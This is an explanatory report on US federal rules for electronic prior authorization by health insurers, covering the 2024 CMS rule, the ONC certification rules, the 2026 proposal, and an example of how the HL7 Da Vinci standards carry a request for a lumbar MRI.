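# Federal rules on electronic prior authorization and the discretion health insurers keep

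## What is prior authorization, and who decides that care is medically necessary?

Prior authorization is an insurer's approval of a medical item or service, required before the patient receives it. A doctor who wants to order a scan, an operation or a wheelchair sends the insurer a request with supporting records. If the insurer refuses, it will not pay for the treatment. The patient may still get it, but for most patients a refusal has nearly the same effect as forbidding the treatment.

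Prior authorization is also called preauthorization, prior approval or precertification. According to the *Preauthorization* entry in the glossary of HealthCare.gov, the federal insurance website, plans may not require it in an emergency, and an approval does not guarantee that the plan will cover the cost. An approval settles that the care is medically necessary, but the insurer can still refuse to pay for another reason, for instance because the patient left the plan before the operation.

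The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) is the federal agency that runs Medicare and oversees Medicaid. It published its Interoperability and Prior Authorization final rule (the 2024 rule) in the Federal Register as *Medicare and Medicaid Programs; Patient Protection and Affordable Care Act; Advancing Interoperability* (2024). The rule divides a prior authorization into a request from the provider and a decision by the payer. A regulator can therefore change how requests and answers are sent without changing how the insurer reaches its decision, and the federal government has mostly done this.

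Insurers say they require prior authorization to control costs and protect quality. CMS (2023) accepted both reasons in a rule on Medicare Advantage, the private Medicare plans, reasoning that reviewing care in advance helps plans avoid unnecessary services, which contains costs and spares patients treatment they do not need. *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026), from the health policy research organization KFF, calls the practice one of the main tools for restraining costs in American health care. Many doctors and hospitals earn more when they provide more care, and insured patients pay only part of the price, so neither side has much reason to turn down a test of doubtful value. Prior authorization lets the insurer, which pays the rest, check whether the care is needed. But an insurer keeps more of its premiums when it pays for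 less care, which is why many patients and doctors distrust that check.

Their complaints concern delay, paperwork and wrongful denial. KFF reports that nearly seven in ten insured adults call prior authorization a burden. In its July 2025 poll, 24% said their insurer had delayed a service, treatment or medication in the previous two years, though that figure includes drugs and relies on what patients remember. CMS describes prior authorization as a significant source of burden and burnout among providers. Insurers reverse a considerable share of the denials that patients or doctors appeal, although sometimes the only problem was that the first request lacked a document.

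### Medical necessity

Medical necessity is the standard that care must meet before an insurer will cover it. The United States has no single definition of it. Medicare's standard comes from Section 1862 of the Social Security Act (Social Security Administration, *Exclusions from Coverage and Medicare as Secondary Payer*), which bars payment for items and services that are "not reasonable and necessary for the diagnosis or treatment of illness or injury".

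In private insurance, the policy defines medical necessity. The Maryland Insurance Administration's *Understanding Medical Necessity*, a state regulator's guide for consumers, describes the usual definition as care that a prudent physician would give, in line with accepted standards of practice and at a level likely to be effective. The care must not be mainly for anyone's convenience, and it must not be experimental or cosmetic. It also must not cost more than an alternative that works at least as well, so price is part of the definition even though the term sounds purely medical.

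One insurer may use several definitions of medical necessity. Cigna's *Medical Necessity Definitions* sets out four, which vary with the type of provider and whether the patient belongs to one of its plans for seniors. Definitions also differ over whose judgment counts, as those collected in the National Academies' *Essential Health Benefits* (2012) show. Under one, care is necessary if a physician exercising prudent clinical judgment would provide it. Under another, the treating physician recommends the care and the health plan's medical director, or a physician standing in for the director, determines whether it meets the conditions, so the insurer's decision is part of the definition.

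Words such as "reasonable" and "prudent" are too vague to decide many cases, so insurers use clinical criteria, which are written conditions for judging whether a service is necessary. For example, a plan's criteria might allow a knee MRI once six weeks of physical therapy have failed to relieve the pain. A patient who has done four weeks, and whose knee now locks when she climbs stairs, does not meet that condition. Whether she needs the scan depends on what her doctor found in the exam, so a reviewer has to read her records and make a judgment.

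Federal regulations for Medicare Advantage require both steps. Under the current section 422.101 of title 42 in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, an insurer must base each decision on the coverage criteria and the "reasonable and necessary" standard. It must also consider the patient's medical history, the physician's recommendations and the clinical notes and, where appropriate, involve its medical director. An insurer that checked only whether the knee patient met the six-week condition would have done part of what the regulation requires.

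A doctor recommends care, but the insurer decides whether to pay for it. The Maryland Insurance Administration describes a doctor's order as the first evidence of medical necessity. The insurer may then ask for a letter explaining why the patient needs the treatment, which it reviews alongside the medical records and its own policy.

### Review, denial and appeal

Prior authorization is one form of utilization review, in which an insurer examines whether care is medically necessary. The insurer can do this before treatment, during it (concurrent review, for example of further days in a hospital bed) or afterwards (retrospective review). KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026) notes that state and federal definitions of utilization review differ. Utilization review overlaps with claims review, in which the insurer decides after the care whether to pay the bill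 and how much. Insurers review emergency treatment afterwards, and the test is whether a prudent person without medical training would have thought the condition was an emergency.

A request made in advance is expedited if waiting the normal time could seriously endanger the patient's life, health or recovery. All other advance requests are standard. CMS's *Prior Authorization API* lists three possible responses to either kind under the 2024 rule: the insurer approves the request, denies it with a specific reason, or asks for more information. A request is "pended" when the insurer holds it for more information or further review.

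A denial is a refusal to approve care or pay for it. State laws often call it an adverse determination. Some denials are based on medical necessity and others on the contract, as when a plan excludes a service for everyone. According to KFF, most state laws on artificial intelligence in this field govern individual judgments of medical necessity and do not necessarily apply to denials based on an exclusion.

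A patient who disagrees with a denial can file an internal appeal, which asks the insurer to reconsider, and the doctor can often file it on the patient's behalf. External review takes the dispute to an entity independent of the plan. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 set minimum federal standards for internal appeals and gave people with private coverage the option of external review. In Medicare Advantage, a case moves to an independent reviewer automatically when the insurer upholds its own denial. Medicaid managed care and the marketplaces have no such automatic step, according to KFF, so patients there have to know about any outside review and ask for it. Few denials reach even an internal appeal, so for most patients the insurer's first decision stands.

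### Who regulates which coverage

The rights and duties in all this depend on the kind of coverage a patient has.

| Coverage | Who runs it and pays for care | Who makes the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Traditional Medicare | The federal government, for people aged 65 and over and some younger people with disabilities | Congress and CMS |
| Medicare Advantage | Private insurers, which the government pays to cover people in Medicare | Congress and CMS |
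| Medicaid and the Children's Health Insurance Program (CHIP) | States, with federal money, for people on low incomes; states pay providers directly or hire managed care plans | CMS sets the federal rules; states add their own, partly through contracts with the plans |
| Marketplace plans | Private insurers, selling to individuals through exchanges under the Affordable Care Act | State insurance regulators, above a federal minimum; CMS also regulates plans on the exchanges that the federal government runs |
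| Fully insured employer plans | An insurer, from which the employer buys a policy | State insurance regulators for the policy; the US Department of Labor for the employer's plan |
| Self-funded plans | The employer, which usually hires an insurer to administer the plan | The Department of Labor; most state insurance law does not apply |

Employees can find the plans in the last two rows hard to tell apart, because their cards may show the same insurer's name in both cases. In a self-funded plan, the insurer only administers the benefits, and the employer keeps the money saved by a denial. The Employee Retirement Income Security Act (ERISA), the federal law on workplace benefits, exempts these plans from most state insurance law. KFF reports that most workers with employer coverage are in self-funded plans, so a state's strict limits on prior authorization don't cover many of its residents.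 ERISA does require a "full and fair" review of every claim, but the Department of Labor has not yet explained what that phrase means when software does some of the reviewing.

A company can also appear in several rows. UnitedHealth Group, for example, sells Medicare Advantage, Medicaid managed care and marketplace plans. It may receive requests for the same scan from three patients and have to follow a different prior authorization procedure for each.

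The 2024 rule applies only to Medicare Advantage insurers, state Medicaid and CHIP agencies, the managed care plans those agencies hire, and insurers selling on the federally run exchanges. CMS explains in its FAQ that the exchange plans are the only commercial plans the rule covers. Other insurers and employer plans may follow it voluntarily. The rule does not cover traditional Medicare.

### What "automation" can mean

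The federal government has not told insurers to let computers decide on treatment, but a reader could easily think so because the 2024 rule is often described as automating prior authorization. The consultancy McDermott+ wrote in *CMS Releases Advancing Interoperability and Improving Prior Authorization Processes Final Rule* (2024) that certain payers would have to "automate their prior authorization processes", and KFF describes the rule's aim in similar words. The confusion comes from using the word "automate" for three different activities.

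The knee patient's doctor works in an electronic health record system (EHR), the software in which clinicians keep records and place orders. The EHR checks with the insurer's system whether the scan needs approval and which records the insurer wants to see, then sends them and later receives the answer. The two systems connect through an application programming interface (API), a defined way for one computer system to query another. The API replaces phone calls, faxes and web forms, but a nurse at the insurer may still read every page of the records.

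Software can apply a plan's written criteria by checking, for example, whether the record shows six weeks of physical therapy and whether the pain persisted. KFF notes that decision trees of this sort have long generated approvals. Newer AI tools can learn from an insurer's past claims and predict the likely determination, rather than check a list of conditions. Both kinds of software produce a recommendation, and the insurer may leave the decision to a person who sees it.

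A plan can let a computer issue the final answer without anyone reviewing the case first. If the answer is yes, this is called an automated approval. A mistaken approval costs the plan the price of a scan, but after a mistaken denial the patient goes without the scan or spends weeks contesting the refusal. Automatic denials don't require advanced technology. KFF describes a Department of Labor case against a large third-party administrator, a company that processes claims for employers' plans. The department alleged that the company had denied claims automatically and in bulk, without evaluating medical necessity individually. The allegations did not necessarily involve AI, and the case ended in a settlement that included a fund for the affected patients.

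The federal mandate concerns the exchange of requests. CMS's *Prior Authorization Application Programming Interface Workflow* divides the process into nine steps, from the doctor's recommendation to the arrival of the decision in the doctor's system. The insurer's review is a separate step between receiving the request and sending the response. The required API must carry both the request and the response. The 2024 rule also sets deadlines for most of the insurers it covers and requires all of them to give a specific reason for a denial, but it does not require any of them to use software to apply the criteria or make the decision.

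Better exchange may still encourage the other two. Software can check a request more easily when the patient's history arrives as organized data rather than a faxed page, and KFF expects the new connections to make more data available to AI tools in coverage decisions. Insurers would choose whether to use such tools. CMS has given insurers until January 1, 2027, to meet most of the API requirements, and an insurer could meet them while having nurses and physicians read every request. An insurer outside the rule that still takes requests by fax could scan the pages and run an algorithm on them today.

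## What do the federal rules require of insurers and of electronic health record systems?

CMS's Interoperability and Patient Access rule of 2020 required insurers in the federal programs to run a Patient Access API, which lets patients use a health app to collect the claims, cost-sharing details and clinical data that the insurer holds (CMS and ONC, 2026). (ONC, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology, sets federal standards for medical software.) The 2024 rule added prior authorization records to that API and required three more APIs, which connect the insurer to doctors and to other insurers. It also set requirements for handling prior authorization requests, however they arrive. A proposal of April 2026 would extend much of this to drugs.

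An insurer's API is of little use if the doctor's EHR cannot query it. ONC certifies software that can, and CMS adjusts Medicare payments to encourage hospitals and clinicians to use that software, but the government does not require software companies to build the capability.

### Which insurers, and which care

The 2024 rule applies to insurers in Medicare Advantage, Medicaid, CHIP and the federally run exchanges, including state agencies, and calls them "impacted payers". It does not cover traditional Medicare or employer plans. It also excludes plans sold on exchanges that states run themselves, according to *CMS Final Rule Requires Payers to Modify Prior Authorization, Create New APIs*, a summary by the law firm Manatt. Two people with similar marketplace plans from the same company can therefore have different federal rights if only one of them lives in a state with its own exchange.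 The rule also excludes insurers that sell to small employers through the federal exchanges, though the 2026 proposal would cover them.

Employers can promise reforms that no rule requires of them. *5 major companies pledge faster, electronic prior authorizations* (LaPointe, 2026) reports that five large companies, including Amazon, Google and Meta, agreed in October 2026 to reform prior authorization in their self-funded plans, which cover millions of people. CMS could not use the 2024 rule to enforce such a promise.

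The 2024 rule also leaves out all drugs, both those a pharmacy dispenses and those a doctor administers. It gives a Medicare Advantage insurer a week to answer a request for a knee MRI but sets no deadline for a request to inject a drug into that knee, although other regulations may. CMS explained that prior authorization for drugs uses different processes and electronic standards. Many commenters were unconvinced, and some told CMS that by omitting drugs it was ignoring the biggest cause of delayed care.

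### Duties since January 2026

The first group of requirements took effect in January 2026. Insurers can meet them without new technology, and they apply even to an insurer that receives every request by fax.

Most covered insurers must now answer a standard request within seven calendar days and an expedited request within 72 hours. The earlier limit for standard requests in Medicare Advantage was 14 days, according to an analysis on JD Supra, a site that publishes law firms' commentary. CMS allows an extension of up to 14 days in certain circumstances, so an insurer can sometimes take up to three weeks to answer a standard request. In Medicaid and CHIP, state law can set a shorter limit.

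Marketplace insurers still follow an older timetable, which gives them up to 15 days to answer a standard request. They must answer an expedited one as soon as the patient's condition demands, and within 72 hours at most. These limits come from the federal claims rules for employer plans, which another regulation extends to individual insurance. CMS chose not to shorten them in 2024 because the federal exchanges would then have had different deadlines from the rest of the private market. Commenters objected that marketplace patients deserved the same protection as everyone else the rule covers. If neither insurer takes an extension, a marketplace patient can wait more than twice as long for a routine answer as a Medicare Advantage patient.

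Every covered insurer, including marketplace insurers, must give the provider a specific reason when it denies a request. According to the fact sheet CMS (2024) issued with the rule, this applies however the doctor sent the request, and the insurer may reply by web portal, fax, email, mail or phone. CMS wanted denials to be clear enough for a doctor to correct and resubmit the request. Suppose the insurer denies the knee patient's scan because its criteria call for six weeks of physical therapy and her records show four. If the insurer tells her doctor this, the doctor can reply with the exam findings about the locking knee. Without a reason, the doctor would have to guess whether a document was missing or the reviewer disagreed about the treatment.

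The 2024 rule requires insurers to explain a denial but does not limit the grounds for one. The insurer in this example must disclose that it applied a six-week condition, but the rule has no test for whether six weeks is the right number. Existing rules on denial notices, which often require written notice, still apply.

Covered insurers must also post figures on their prior authorization decisions on their own websites every year. CMS set March 31, 2026, as the date for the first set and offers an optional template. Insurers must separately report to CMS each year how much patients use the Patient Access API. CMS collects these usage figures to judge whether the API is working, and insurers do not have to post them.

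| Duty under the 2024 rule | Starts | Medicare Advantage, Medicaid and CHIP | Insurers on federally run exchanges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer standard requests in 7 days and expedited ones in 72 hours | January 2026 | Yes | No; older limits of 15 days and 72 hours apply |
| Give a specific reason for each denial | January 2026 | Yes | Yes |
| Publish prior authorization figures every year | First set due March 31, 2026 | Yes | Yes |
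| Report use of the Patient Access API to CMS | January 2026 | Yes | Yes |
| Add prior authorization records to the Patient Access API | January 2027 | Yes | Yes |
| Run a Provider Access API | January 2027 | Yes | Yes |
| Run a Payer-to-Payer API | January 2027 | Yes | Yes |
| Run a Prior Authorization API | January 2027 | Yes | Yes |

None of these duties extends to drugs, and the exact starting dates vary somewhat by type of insurer.

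### The four APIs due in January 2027

Only one of the four APIs carries requests for approval. The other three let people see data the insurer already holds, including records of past decisions.

Through the Patient Access API, patients will be able to see prior authorization information in the same app that shows their claims. CMS expects this to help them understand the process and how it affects their care. The knee patient could check the status of her doctor's request without phoning the insurer.

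The Provider Access API gives doctors in the insurer's network similar data about patients they are treating. It covers claims, records of visits, prior authorizations and the items in the United States Core Data for Interoperability, a federal list of standard health data. It leaves out what the insurer paid other providers and what the patient owed. The insurer must keep a process for matching patients to their doctors, so that doctors can obtain records only for their own patients. Patients can opt out, and the insurer must explain how in plain language.

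A patient who changes insurers can have her records sent to the new insurer through the Payer-to-Payer API. CMS reversed the default here, so data move only if the patient opts in. The old insurer has to share only data from the five years before the request. These data include certain prior authorizations, so the new insurer could learn that the old one had approved a treatment the patient has not yet finished. CMS describes the purpose as continuity of care, and its summary of the API's requirements includes a duty to receive the information but no duty to honor the earlier approval.

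The doctor's EHR uses the Prior Authorization API to ask for approval. The January 2027 deadline still stood in November 2026, although *Few payers are ready for looming electronic prior authorization deadline* (Heath, 2026) reported a survey in which only one payer in ten was completely ready. By then, federal agencies were arranging events where insurers, providers and software developers could test their connections, according to *ONC invites orgs to test electronic prior authorization* (Vaidya, 2026).

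### What the Prior Authorization API must do

CMS requires each insurer's API to be "populated with its list of covered items and services" and to be able to "identify documentation requirements for prior authorization approval". The API must also carry the request and the insurer's response, which is an approval, a denial with its reason, or a request for more information. An approval must state the date or circumstance that ends it.

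These functions all concern the exchange of information, and none requires the insurer's computer to evaluate the patient's records. A request could arrive through the API immediately, wait days for a nurse to review it, and still comply with the rule if the insurer answered within the time limit for its type of coverage. The rule sets no shorter limit for electronic requests. Insurers may also respond by asking for more information, so CMS evidently did not expect every exchange to end in an immediate approval or denial.

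The rule also doesn't change any clinical criteria. The insurer still decides which services need approval and what proof to ask for, and the rule requires it to make both available to the doctor's software through the API. This saves the doctor from having to look for the requirements on a website or learn them from a denial. But an insurer could double the number of services on its list and still comply by loading the longer list into the API.

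CMS's summary of the rule's provisions lists no requirement to use algorithms and no restriction on them. Other rules limit how Medicare Advantage insurers use software to judge medical necessity. Federal agencies hope that better information exchange will lead to quicker decisions. ONC's *Electronic Prior Authorization Fact Sheet* (2025) says certified software will "help automate and streamline prior authorization" and bring more timely treatment decisions. That is a forecast about how insurers and doctors will use the connection, and insurers could comply with the 2024 rule even if this forecast proved wrong.

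CMS kept to the same boundary when it revised the rules for hospitals in 2026. Several commenters asked it to make insurers answer faster, look into the large gap between initial denials and appeal results, and curb what they called "deny first, appeal later" practices. CMS considered the comments outside the scope of its proposals and pointed to other efforts in the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), according to HFMA's *Fiscal Year 2027 Medicare Hospital Inpatient Prospective Payment System* (2026), a summary by a hospital finance association.

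### Required standards, recommended guides and the older format

Two computer systems can exchange a request only if they agree on its format. The 2024 rule bases all the APIs on Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources (FHIR), a standard that divides health data into defined units, such as a patient, an order or an insurance policy, which one system can request from another. CMS's table *Required API Interoperability Standards* lists what each API must use. The Prior Authorization API must use FHIR release 4.0.1, a guide to representing common American health data in FHIR (US Core), and a method for giving software secure permission to connect (SMART App Launch).

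These standards set the general rules for exchanging data but include little that is specific to prior authorization. Three further FHIR guides provide that detail. Coverage Requirements Discovery (CRD) covers finding out whether a service needs approval, Documentation Templates and Rules (DTR) covers assembling the records, and Prior Authorization Support (PAS) covers submitting the request. In 2024 CMS "strongly" encouraged insurers to use the three guides but did not require them to.

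An insurer can therefore satisfy the rule with an API that uses FHIR in its own way. A hospital that deals with twenty insurers could then face twenty variations, roughly as it does now with web portals. The case for waiting to require the guides was that they were still changing, and a regulation that fixed an early version might have forced insurers to build something already out of date. CMS also lets insurers use a newer version of a required standard if ONC has approved it and the change does not disrupt anyone's access to the data.

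The new APIs could also conflict with the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA), which requires health plans and providers to use standard formats when they exchange certain administrative messages electronically. The standard format for prior authorization is the X12 278 message. An insurer that built its API wholly on FHIR would have complied with the 2024 rule but violated the HIPAA requirement.

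CMS dealt with the conflict by promising not to enforce the older requirement. On February 28, 2024, its National Standards Group announced that it would take no action against organizations that leave the X12 278 out of a FHIR-based prior authorization process. An insurer can use FHIR alone or with the X12 format, and can still offer X12-only transactions to providers who want them. Lawyers call this enforcement discretion. The HIPAA standard remains in the regulations, and the agency could in principle withdraw its promise.

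### Exemptions and enforcement

Some covered insurers can get more time or be excused from the requirements for the new APIs. Under the 2024 rule, a state Medicaid or CHIP agency may ask for up to one extra year to build them. If at least 90% of its enrollees are in managed care plans, it may ask for an exemption, since few patients would use an API that served only the other enrollees. A marketplace insurer can apply for an exception by explaining why it cannot comply. Medicare Advantage insurers have no comparable option.

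CMS enforces the rule through the powers it already holds over each program. It can impose sanctions and civil penalties on a Medicare Advantage insurer, withhold federal money from a state that breaks Medicaid rules, and penalize a marketplace insurer or remove its plans from the exchange. The rule did not add a special fine for a missing API or a late answer, and a missed deadline does not turn a request into an approval. The existing penalties are severe for one slow reply to a doctor and better suited to an insurer that fails persistently, and CMS has to notice the failure before it can act.

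The 2026 proposal would make failures easier to notice. Insurers would have to report the address of each of their APIs, so that CMS could publish it, and figures on how much the APIs are used. Anyone could then see if an insurer had listed no working address. The proposal's new civil penalty applies to manufacturers and purchasing organizations that deny CMS timely access to documents for an audit, and is unrelated to prior authorization.

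### What software makers must build

ONC runs a certification program for medical software. Its *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026) describes the program as voluntary, and a company can sell an EHR without a certificate. But hospitals and clinicians need certified software to do well in Medicare's payment programs, so most companies that sell to them have reason to take part.

In 2025 ONC added electronic prior authorization to the program through a rule called HTI-4, which it published inside that year's payment rule for hospitals. HTI-4 took effect on October 1, 2025. It has three certification criteria for electronic prior authorization, one for each of the CRD, DTR and PAS guides. A developer may certify a product to one or more of them. For example, a company that sells only a tool for assembling records could certify it to DTR alone. A hospital that wanted to handle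 a whole request with certified software would need products that cover all three.

No rule obliges a developer to build any of this. ONC stated in its October 2025 fact sheet that there were "currently no requirements for developers to implement these criteria". The obligations begin once a company decides to certify:

- Software certified for CRD must be able to trigger a query to the insurer while the clinician is working, and software certified for PAS must be able to receive notices when data change.
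- For both of these, the developer has to publish technical documentation detailed enough for another company to connect to the product, including its functions, its data types and how it handles errors.
- The developer must also follow ONC's general conditions for certified APIs.

HTI-4 was stricter about prescriptions. Prior authorization messages used to be optional for certified electronic prescribing software. ONC's *HTI-4 Overview and Key Dates* (2025) lists nine that are now compulsory when a developer certifies a product to the newer prescribing standard. They let a doctor start a request for a drug, submit it, cancel it and appeal a refusal, and they carry the insurer's replies. A developer seeking that certificate must therefore support prior authorization for drugs, which the 2024 rule leaves out, but does not have to support it for scans and operations, which the rule covers.

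ONC changed the certification program again in October 2026 with a deregulatory rule called HTI-5. Landi (2026), in *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements*, reported that the rule should save $1.5 billion in compliance costs and that ONC had significantly scaled back the overhaul it proposed in December 2025. HTI-5 addresses certification criteria such as family health history, lists of implanted devices and reports to public health agencies, but not the three for electronic prior authorization. Those three criteria also fit ONC's stated aim of removing older requirements not based on FHIR and concentrating the program on FHIR-based APIs. In the same document, ONC looks forward to AI systems that combine FHIR with newer methods of connecting language models to data. That passage concerns how systems might exchange records and does not require insurers to let AI decide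 a request.

ONC changed the versions of the guides more than it changed the criteria. In July 2026 it adopted new versions of CRD, DTR and PAS and withdrew the versions in HTI-4, effective October 1, 2026 (ONC, 2026). It had proposed allowing both sets until January 2028, which most commenters preferred because companies could then finish the work they had begun. ONC decided that having both sets in use at once would make it harder for systems to work together, and it described the differences between them as small.

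| Federal document | CRD version | DTR version | PAS version | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 rule | 2.0.1 | 2.0.0 | 2.0.1 | CMS recommends the guides to insurers |
| HTI-4 (October 2025) | 2.1.0 | 2.1.0 | 2.1.0 | Developers who seek certification must use them |
| Hospital payment rule (October 2026) | 2.2.1 | 2.2.0 | 2.2.1 | Replace the HTI-4 versions; binding on insurers only if CMS completes its 2026 proposal |

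Software developers disputed that the differences were small, or at least that anyone could adopt the new versions quickly. According to HFMA's summary, some commenters noted that insurers were still investing in version 2.1 and that tools for testing the new CRD guide had come out only in early June 2026. They estimated that development, certification and installation would take 12 to 18 months, so most hospitals would not be using version 2.2 until late 2027 or 2028. As a result, in January 2027 an insurer may offer an API built on one version of the guides, or on none of them, to a hospital whose software supplier is certifying to another. Commenters urged the agencies to test whether real systems could work together across versions. ONC agreed that such testing was needed but adopted the new versions anyway.

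### What clinicians and hospitals must do

The 2024 rule adds a measure called Electronic Prior Authorization to two programs that tie Medicare payments to the use of EHRs, one for clinicians and one for hospitals. Providers report, yes or no, whether they requested at least one prior authorization through an insurer's API during the year. CMS had first proposed to measure the share of requests that a provider sent this way. The rule does not require doctors to stop using fax machines.

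Hospitals were originally due to report the measure from 2027, but CMS's *FY 2027 Hospital Inpatient Prospective Payment System* (2026) makes it an optional bonus that year and mandatory from 2028. According to HFMA, a hospital earns ten bonus points for answering yes for 2027, with no penalty for answering no. CMS said that hospitals need more time to buy, install and test the software, and acknowledged that the new versions of the guides would make this harder.

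From 2028, a hospital that answers no without a valid excuse fails the minimum requirements of the whole program, even though the measure no longer earns points. CMS then cuts the yearly increase in the hospital's payment rates by three quarters of the market basket, the index of hospital costs on which the increase is based. At 2027 rates, the cut would be 2.4 percentage points, which would turn an increase of 2.3% into a decrease of 0.1%.

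A hospital is excused if it orders nothing that needs prior authorization, or if none of the insurers that require approval for its orders has a compliant API. The second exclusion protects hospitals from penalties for their insurers' delays. If even one of those insurers offers a compliant API for something the hospital orders, the hospital is expected to use it at least once.

Under CMS's definition, a request counts only if the hospital uses certified software to query the insurer's API and receives a response that the request is satisfied, approved or denied. Because a denial counts, a hospital could pass the measure in a year when its insurers refused every electronic request it sent. A hospital could also pass if it sent one request through the API and thousands by fax. CMS has asked for comments on a future measure that would cover a larger share of requests. Hospitals replied that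 their results would depend heavily on insurers and software companies, which they do not control.

For clinicians, the 2024 rule placed the measure in the Merit-based Incentive Payment System (MIPS), which raises or lowers their Medicare payments according to a yearly score. The rule had clinicians report the measure from 2027, with an effect on payments in 2029, and offered exclusions as it did for hospitals. In its proposed physician fee rule for 2027, CMS suggested a more demanding version, in which the clinician's request would follow the complete process in all three guides. CMS told hospitals that it was "very strongly considering" proposing the same for them if it adopted the change for clinicians. The final fee rule ends the traditional form of MIPS by 2031, according to *CMS Finalizes CY 2027 Physician Fee Schedule to Accelerate Value-Based Prevention* (Pennic, 2026).

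A doctor outside these programs faces no federal penalty for continuing to use the phone. Even a doctor in MIPS may decide that the measure is not worth the cost of new software, because the measure is one part of a larger score.

### The 2026 proposed rule

In April 2026 CMS and ONC proposed to fill several gaps in the 2024 rule, the largest of which concerns drugs. Starting on October 1, 2027, covered insurers would have to support electronic prior authorization for every drug that needs approval.

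The method would depend on whether the patient's medical or pharmacy benefit pays for the drug. Health plans usually pay for drugs that a doctor administers under the medical benefit, and for drugs from a pharmacy under the pharmacy benefit. Requests for medical-benefit drugs would go through the Prior Authorization API, along with requests for scans and operations. For pharmacy drugs, insurers would follow standards from the National Council for Prescription Drug Programs, which pharmacies and prescribing software already use. One standard carries the prior authorization request, and another lets the doctor see, while prescribing, whether the plan covers a drug and what the patient would pay. Medicare drug plans already have to support the request standard, so the new work for pharmacy drugs would fall mainly on Medicaid, CHIP and marketplace insurers.

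The proposal would also shorten insurers' deadlines for decisions and align them across CMS programs. CMS says this is part of an effort to make prior authorization more reliable and transparent for patients. Insurers would also have to disclose more about their decisions and denial rates, according to *CMS-0062 Proposals in the FY2027 CMS IPPS Final Rule*, a page from WEDI, an industry group on health data exchange. Insurers would have to use the CRD, DTR and PAS guides, which CMS only recommended in 2024. They could use any version that ONC had adopted and not retired, so CMS would not have to rewrite its rule each time a guide changed.

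One part of the proposal would make FHIR the official HIPAA standard for prior authorization, which would give the 2024 promise of non-enforcement a firmer legal basis. HIPAA applies to health plans in general, including most employer plans, as well as to providers and the clearinghouses that pass messages between them. If HHS adopts the change, organizations that exchange these requests electronically would have to use FHIR even if the 2024 rule doesn't bind them. A self-funded employer plan, for example, would use the same technical standard as Medicare Advantage, but it would not have to meet the seven-day deadline or publish figures, because HIPAA's transaction standards govern only the form of the messages.

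The proposal is more tentative about the insurer's clinical judgment. In it, CMS requests information about step therapy, which requires a patient to try one treatment, usually a cheaper one, before the plan will pay for another. Step therapy is a condition of coverage rather than a way of sending data, so a rule limiting it would restrict the insurer's choice of criteria. The request itself imposes no such restriction, and CMS would have to write a further proposal before it could regulate step therapy based on the replies.

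The comment period closed on June 15, 2026, and the agencies have completed only one piece of the proposal. The hospital payment rule that CMS released on July 31 contains the new versions of the guides, which became the federal standards on October 1. HFMA notes that CMS did not decide in that rule whether or when insurers must conform to them. CMS left that for a separate final rule, which had apparently not appeared by early December 2026. The requirements on drugs, the shorter deadlines and the mandatory use of the guides are therefore still proposals, and the October 1, 2027, date does not yet bind insurers.

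## How does an electronic request travel from the doctor's order to the insurer's answer?

Suppose a woman with a Medicare Advantage plan has had lower back pain for two months. Her doctor orders an MRI of the lumbar spine, and her plan requires prior authorization for that scan. If the doctor's EHR and the insurer's computers both follow the CRD, DTR and PAS guides, software can determine that the scan needs approval, gather the evidence and send the request before she leaves the room. She may even have an answer by then, depending on how the insurer reviews requests and where the evidence is in her record.

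The guides come from Da Vinci, a project of Health Level Seven (HL7), the organization that publishes the FHIR standard. Insurers are not required to follow the guides, so a real exchange may differ from the one HL7 describes.

The insurer's clinical criteria determine what the software has to find. Cohere Health's *Magnetic Resonance Imaging (MRI), Lumbar Spine* (2025) is a Medicare Advantage policy from a company that reviews requests for insurers. Its grounds for a scan include suspected cancer or infection, new or worsening symptoms in someone who has had spine surgery, and symptoms that persist after six weeks of conservative management (treatment short of surgery, such as physical therapy). If this patient's insurer has a similar policy and persistent pain is her only ground for a scan, the insurer will want evidence of six weeks of conservative management.

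### The order triggers a query (CRD)

When the doctor signs the order, the EHR queries the insurer's system through CDS Hooks, a standard that lets an EHR call outside software at set moments in a clinician's work, such as the start of a visit or the signing of an order. Under HL7's *Da Vinci* guide to CRD, the query can include the order, the patient's identity and coverage, the names of the doctor and their organization, and the imaging center if the doctor has chosen one. The order usually identifies the scan by a clinical code, but the later bill will use a billing code. HL7 asks EHRs to send both codes where they can, because the insurer might otherwise translate the clinical code into a different billing code than the hospital would.

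The insurer's system can also retrieve data from the patient's record. Along with the query, the EHR sends an access token that temporarily permits this. The token must cover as little of the record as feasible, and HL7 recommends that it expire within 30 seconds. HL7 expects the insurer's system to search the record for the information it needs before anyone asks the doctor to enter it.

The insurer's system can start searching before the doctor signs the order. It can look up the details of the patient's plan at the start of the visit, then retrieve the patient's diagnoses and earlier treatments when the doctor selects the MRI. HL7 encourages this because it leaves less to do when the doctor signs, but it also means that an insurer could retrieve part of a patient's record for an order the doctor then abandons.

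The insurer's computers then apply its rules to determine whether the plan covers the scan, whether the scan needs prior authorization and whether the insurer needs more information. HL7's technical definition of the reply, *StructureDefinition ext coverage information* (2026), specifies codes for each answer. Coverage, for example, can be "covered", "not-covered", "conditional" or "indeterminate". A conditional answer depends on something the insurer does not yet know, such as where the scan will take place, and the reply must name the missing item. An indeterminate answer must include a reason.

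In this case the insurer replies that the plan covers the scan, that the scan needs authorization, and that it wants clinical documentation with the request. The doctor sees the reply, which includes a link to a questionnaire, in the EHR while still working on the order. HL7 also lets insurers use the reply to suggest a different service, such as a cheaper one or the usual first treatment.

The exchange can end here if the insurer's system has found enough information in the record. The system can then return the code "satisfied" with an authorization number, and nobody has to complete a questionnaire or submit a request. HL7 added this option after CMS promised not to enforce the older X12 format, a promise that allowed insurers to issue the number at this stage. This approval is automated, since the reply arrives too quickly for a person to have reviewed the case. HL7 permits but does not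 require insurers to approve care this way.

The doctor may have to wait for the reply before finishing the order, so HL7 requires the insurer's system to answer within five seconds at least 90% of the time. The limit rises to ten seconds for booking an appointment. It is also ten seconds for signing an order if the doctor's organization has sent no query about that patient in the previous 24 hours, because the insurer's system has had no chance to collect data in advance. If the reply is late, the EHR must let the doctor continue without it.

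If an insurer's system cannot work out in time whether the scan needs approval, the insurer can still meet this limit by replying that the plan covers the scan and that a questionnaire will determine the rest. HL7 counts that as a valid response.

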